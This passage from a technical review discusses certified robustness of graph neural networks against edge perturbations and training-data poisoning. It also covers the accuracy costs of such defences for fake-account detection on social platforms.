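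Certified budgets for edges are also small. On Citeseer, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues could certify only 1.7% of a GCN's predictions as both correct and safe against three added edges, compared with 69.1% for the adversarially trained GPRGNN. But they used the 1% chance of adding each missing edge, which makes random edges far outnumber real ones, so GPRGNN probably got most of these answers from the attributes. The previous section's RoBCtrl added about 46 edges per bot, far more than three. FRAUDAR's guarantee against camouflage and SybilRank's bound on accepted sybils are more useful against an operator who adds that many, since neither assumes only a few changes.

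### Certificates for poisoned training data

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, defend against attacks on the training data by dividing the graph's edges into groups and training a separate model on each group. Adding or deleting an edge affects only one group, so it can change only one model's vote. If 56 of 81 models vote "fake" and 25 vote "genuine", at least 16 votes must switch to change the result, so adding or deleting up to 15 edges cannot change the prediction.

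Each group contains very few edges. On Cora-ML, dividing the edges into more than 50 groups leaves the nodes almost unconnected, and the combined model becomes less accurate than a network that ignores links. Changing edges cannot affect such a network, so a certificate is useful only if the model outperforms it. Gosch, Chen and colleagues found that a certificate published in 2025 did not meet this standard.

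ST-GPA adds synthetic links within each group between nodes that a first model confidently assigns to the same class. This restored accuracy to about 76% on Cora-ML and produced useful guarantees. ST-GPA can also certify against wrong training labels by dividing up the labels and adding predicted ones. But it relies on homophily, and its certificate for edges takes too much computation on large graphs. It also assigns edges to groups using the nodes' attributes, which it assumes the attacker can't change, so its guarantee doesn't cover a sybil operator who can rewrite profiles.

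### What robustness costs

Some of the better defences reduce accuracy only slightly on citation networks that are not under attack. RUNG was about as accurate as a GCN, and adversarial training lowered GPRGNN's accuracy by less than one percentage point on Cora-ML and Citeseer. Randomised smoothing can reduce accuracy much more, and the noise used on Citeseer lowered the GCN's accuracy from 72.0% to 38.3%.

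Even a small loss of accuracy could matter on a social platform, where genuine users far outnumber fake accounts. If a platform has a million genuine users and 10,000 fakes, losing one percentage point of accuracy could mean flagging about 10,000 more genuine users. The tests described here mostly report accuracy at sorting papers into several topics, so they don't show how many genuine users a robust detector would flag. A certificate doesn't help with this, because it proves that an answer is stable, not that it is correct.

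Defences probably reduce accuracy more on graphs where linked nodes normally differ. Similarity filters remove useful links from these graphs, and Hou and colleagues tested RUNG mainly on graphs with homophily. Adversarial training is more flexible because GPRGNN can learn to treat a neighbour's class as evidence that a node belongs to a different one. On the Squirrel dataset, adversarial training more than doubled the GCN's accuracy under attack, but accuracy without an attack fell from 42.0% to 37.8%.
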